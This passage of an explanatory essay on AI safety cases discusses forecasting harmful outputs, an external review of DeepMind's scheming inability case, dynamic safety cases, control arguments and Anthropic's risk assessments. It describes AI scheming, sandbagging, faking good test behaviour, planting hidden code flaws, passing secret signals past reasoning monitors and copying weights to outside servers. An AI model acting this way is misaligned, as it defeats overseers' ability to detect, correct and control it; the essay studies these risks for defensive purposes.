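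Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for the riskiest question were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and model, 72% were within that range, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, those outside the range were off by a factor of 3,000 or more on average.

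A safety team should worry most about forecasts that are too low. This method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler one that fits a curve to all the questions. Its forecasts of the share of questions that would reliably produce harmful text were off by an average factor of six or seven, compared with at least 2,000 for the simpler method. It also worked in tests of how instructions from companies deploying a model might lead it to choose power-seeking actions, though only on multiple-choice questions.

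For an inability case, the method helps predict from a small test what would happen under heavy use. It doesn't help predict what the next model will do, because every forecast assumes the same model and the same kind of question. Attackers who learn from their failures would change the kind of question they ask. The method is also easiest to apply when a harmful answer is a short text whose probability the evaluator can calculate directly. For a 20-step attack on a network, an evaluator would have to run the attack many times.

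### A real case, and its reviewers

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability case about scheming for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model schemes when it covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm this way, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

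*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports serious gaps in this argument, which six outside reviewers spent about four person-months checking. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing it. They found that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in real use. DeepMind had not specified whether "the model" included long-term memory and tools, or shown that the model wasn't sandbagging.

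The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it deployed faulty code that sent over four million orders in 45 minutes. Neither failure required concealment. Because both were accidents, they are imperfect evidence about a scheming model, but they show that ordinary controls can miss a single disastrous change.

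Their objection about time is the most relevant to sudden capabilities. DeepMind's policy was to assume that if a model stayed below an alert threshold, any model the company developed before the next regular test would also be below the dangerous level. But situational awareness makes a model more useful, so DeepMind was trying to improve an ability whose absence its safety case relied on. The reviewers wanted the case to state which observations would make it invalid.

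### When should a case expire?

The simplest remedy is to add a margin. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative pass marks, so that the case still holds if an attacker has better techniques or private training data. A developer still has to decide how wide the margin should be, and the numerical buffers in early safety frameworks failed because of this problem.

A developer can also make the claim conditional. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recommends claims that state their context and their assumptions about capabilities. For example, a developer might claim that "this version, with no internet access and at most 100 million tokens per attempt, can't complete the simulated network attack". The claim no longer applies if someone provides internet access or more tokens. The token limit matters because Claude Mythos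 Preview was still improving when it reached the same limit in AISI's tests.

Cârlan and colleagues went further in 2024 with what they call dynamic safety cases. As Lee and colleagues describe the idea, a developer links each claim to live measurements and uses partly automated software to revise the case when the system changes. A developer might monitor assumptions like these:

| Assumption | What to measure | When to reopen the case |
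|---|---|---|
| Attackers can't get more out of the model than the evaluators did | Scores that outsiders reach with new prompts and tools | An outsider beats the evaluators' score |
| The agents can't communicate with one another | Traffic on the services they share | Any unexplained connection |
| The model is far from completing an attack | Steps it completes in a simulation | It completes half of them |

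This is much better than a document that nobody reads after the release, but it only works for assumptions that somebody has written down, and reopening the case takes time. In a later paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues consider a fictional robot manufacturer that wants an AI agent to write its product code. They identify three problems with a plan to take the agent down if it misbehaves. There is a delay between detection and response, the agent's capabilities may grow while the case still counts as valid, and code it has already written may be in customers' robots.

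### Resting the case on safeguards or behaviour

The researchers in the robot study started from DeepMind's inability argument but shifted to a case based on safeguards after listing doubts, including that tools and memory could give the agent extra abilities. Goemans and colleagues describe two alternatives to inability. In a control argument, safeguards prevent harm that the model might be able to cause. In a trustworthiness argument, the model could cause harm but consistently avoids doing so.

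In its April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered both how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt was to succeed. It estimated each separately for six pathways, including planting hidden flaws in code, corrupting the training data of future models, and copying the model to an outside server. The company wrote that limits on the model's access were not enough on their own to rule out any of the six.

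Both halves of the argument still depend on the model's inability to do certain things, though. Safeguards work only if the model can't get past them. Corrupting training data, for example, might require Mythos Preview to use a secret signal without mentioning it in reasoning that monitors can read, and Anthropic thought this might be too difficult for the model. Good behaviour in tests is reassuring only if the model can't fake it, and Anthropic judged that it wasn't good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. A sudden gain in stealth would weaken both halves at once, much as losing a shared power supply disables two pumps.

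Control arguments still have a practical advantage, because a developer can attack its own safeguards, see where they fail and strengthen them. If the only protection is that the model isn't capable enough, the developer has no equivalent way to strengthen it.

### What safety engineers would add

Engineers from other industries complain more broadly that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case from fields like aviation but left out much of the work behind it (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds at an engine are only one step. AI developers tend to start a safety case once the model is finished, and to argue that the model is safe because testers found nothing wrong. This is especially true of inability arguments, since nobody designed the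 model to lack the ability.

Feakins and colleagues want developers to start by identifying hazards, then eliminate or reduce each one, keep a log of them, and maintain the case until they retire the system. They also object that the cyber template goes straight from the claim about novel attacks to the evidence, with no argument between them. The criticism is fair, because monitoring and an emergency plan are evidence that the developer would respond to a novel attack, not that the risk is acceptable. The reviewers of DeepMind's case also found no published hazard analysis behind it. Goemans and colleagues suggest STPA as one way to find the hazards, but leave that work to the developer.

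Feakins and colleagues sketch an example safety case for the claim that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The two hazardous events they consider are deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's goals, and the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, they give arguments about development, deployment and the period afterwards.

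In one analysis, a model's weapons ability comes from its pretraining data, which is too large for a developer to remove every relevant fact. The developer therefore trains the model with human feedback and, because that is imperfect, adds training in which the model learns to reason about safety rules before it answers. Someone with the authority then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, including side effects such as the model flattering users more because of the human feedback.

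The safety case has several layers, which helps with sudden capabilities because a precaution from an earlier stage may still guard against one that the final tests missed. But the case is only a sketch, with evidence from published research on various systems, and both hazards were well known before the exercise began. The exercise doesn't show that hazard analysis would find a capability that nobody had imagined.

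Lee and colleagues offer developers a more systematic set of components for building a safety case. Drawing on a review of 112 studies, they sort claims into three types, arguments into five and evidence into seven, and provide reusable patterns for problems such as updating a model after release. A developer could use the list to notice that its inability case rests entirely on test scores, and add evidence from the model's internal workings or from real use. Their worked example is an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts, so it is still unclear how well the patterns suit dangerous capabilities.

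### Can confidence have a number?

Any of these claims could be wrong, so it would be useful to know how far to trust the whole case. Goemans and colleagues suggest that future versions could give each claim a probability and combine them. Suppose a case needs eight claims to hold and the developer is 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all eight hold is 0.95⁸, or 66%. If they can only be false together, it is 95%, and if at most one can be false, it is 60%. In the independent case, there is a 34% chance that at least one claim is false, but the model may be harmless even then, so 34% is not the chance of disaster.

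The reviewers of DeepMind's case considered this sort of calculation but decided against publishing point estimates, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. More precise arithmetic also would not have settled the main disagreements, which were about whether the tests measured the right thing. The reviewers instead used five verbal grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found that the exercise forced them to examine it closely, but they did not find the results directly useful.

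The reviewers' caution seems right for the case as a whole. A developer can justify a number for the success rate in its tests because it has counted the trials, but it has no comparable data on how often a model that fails such tests turns out to have the capability. Rough probabilities could still help the developer find the weakest claim, as they can in a fault tree.

### What companies say about their next models

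Few published company documents amount to safety cases. DeepMind's scheming case has the most explicit structure, but the reviewers could not tell whether the company had used it to decide on a release or meant it only as research. Anthropic's risk reports have no formal diagram, but they are safety cases in substance because they contain claims, evidence, arguments for each pathway and an overall conclusion. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, prefers risk reports. Feakins and colleagues quote his worry that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and his view that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

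Anthropic argues that its six pathways, together with others that have similar risk factors and safeguards, cover the vast majority of the relevant risk. It doesn't argue that the six include every danger.

The April assessment relies heavily on evidence about the model's behaviour, which can change with the details of its training, so Anthropic warned that the assessment does not automatically extend even to similar models. The company expected to repeat the analysis for any training run that could plausibly change the result. It added that a much more capable model with the same inclinations would probably be riskier, so safeguards have to improve faster than before. Three days later, Anthropic clarified that these remarks covered only failures like those it had seen in Mythos Preview, not every future alignment risk.

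When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 soon afterwards, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. For automated AI research, it still argued that the model lacked the capability, writing that the model remained well below Anthropic's human researchers and engineers. METR's outside tests were consistent with this.

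Safety cases may soon be unable to argue that a capability is absent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that an unreleased model scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, up from 54.8% for Mythos Preview. The report that disclosed this came out in August but covered events only up to 15 July.
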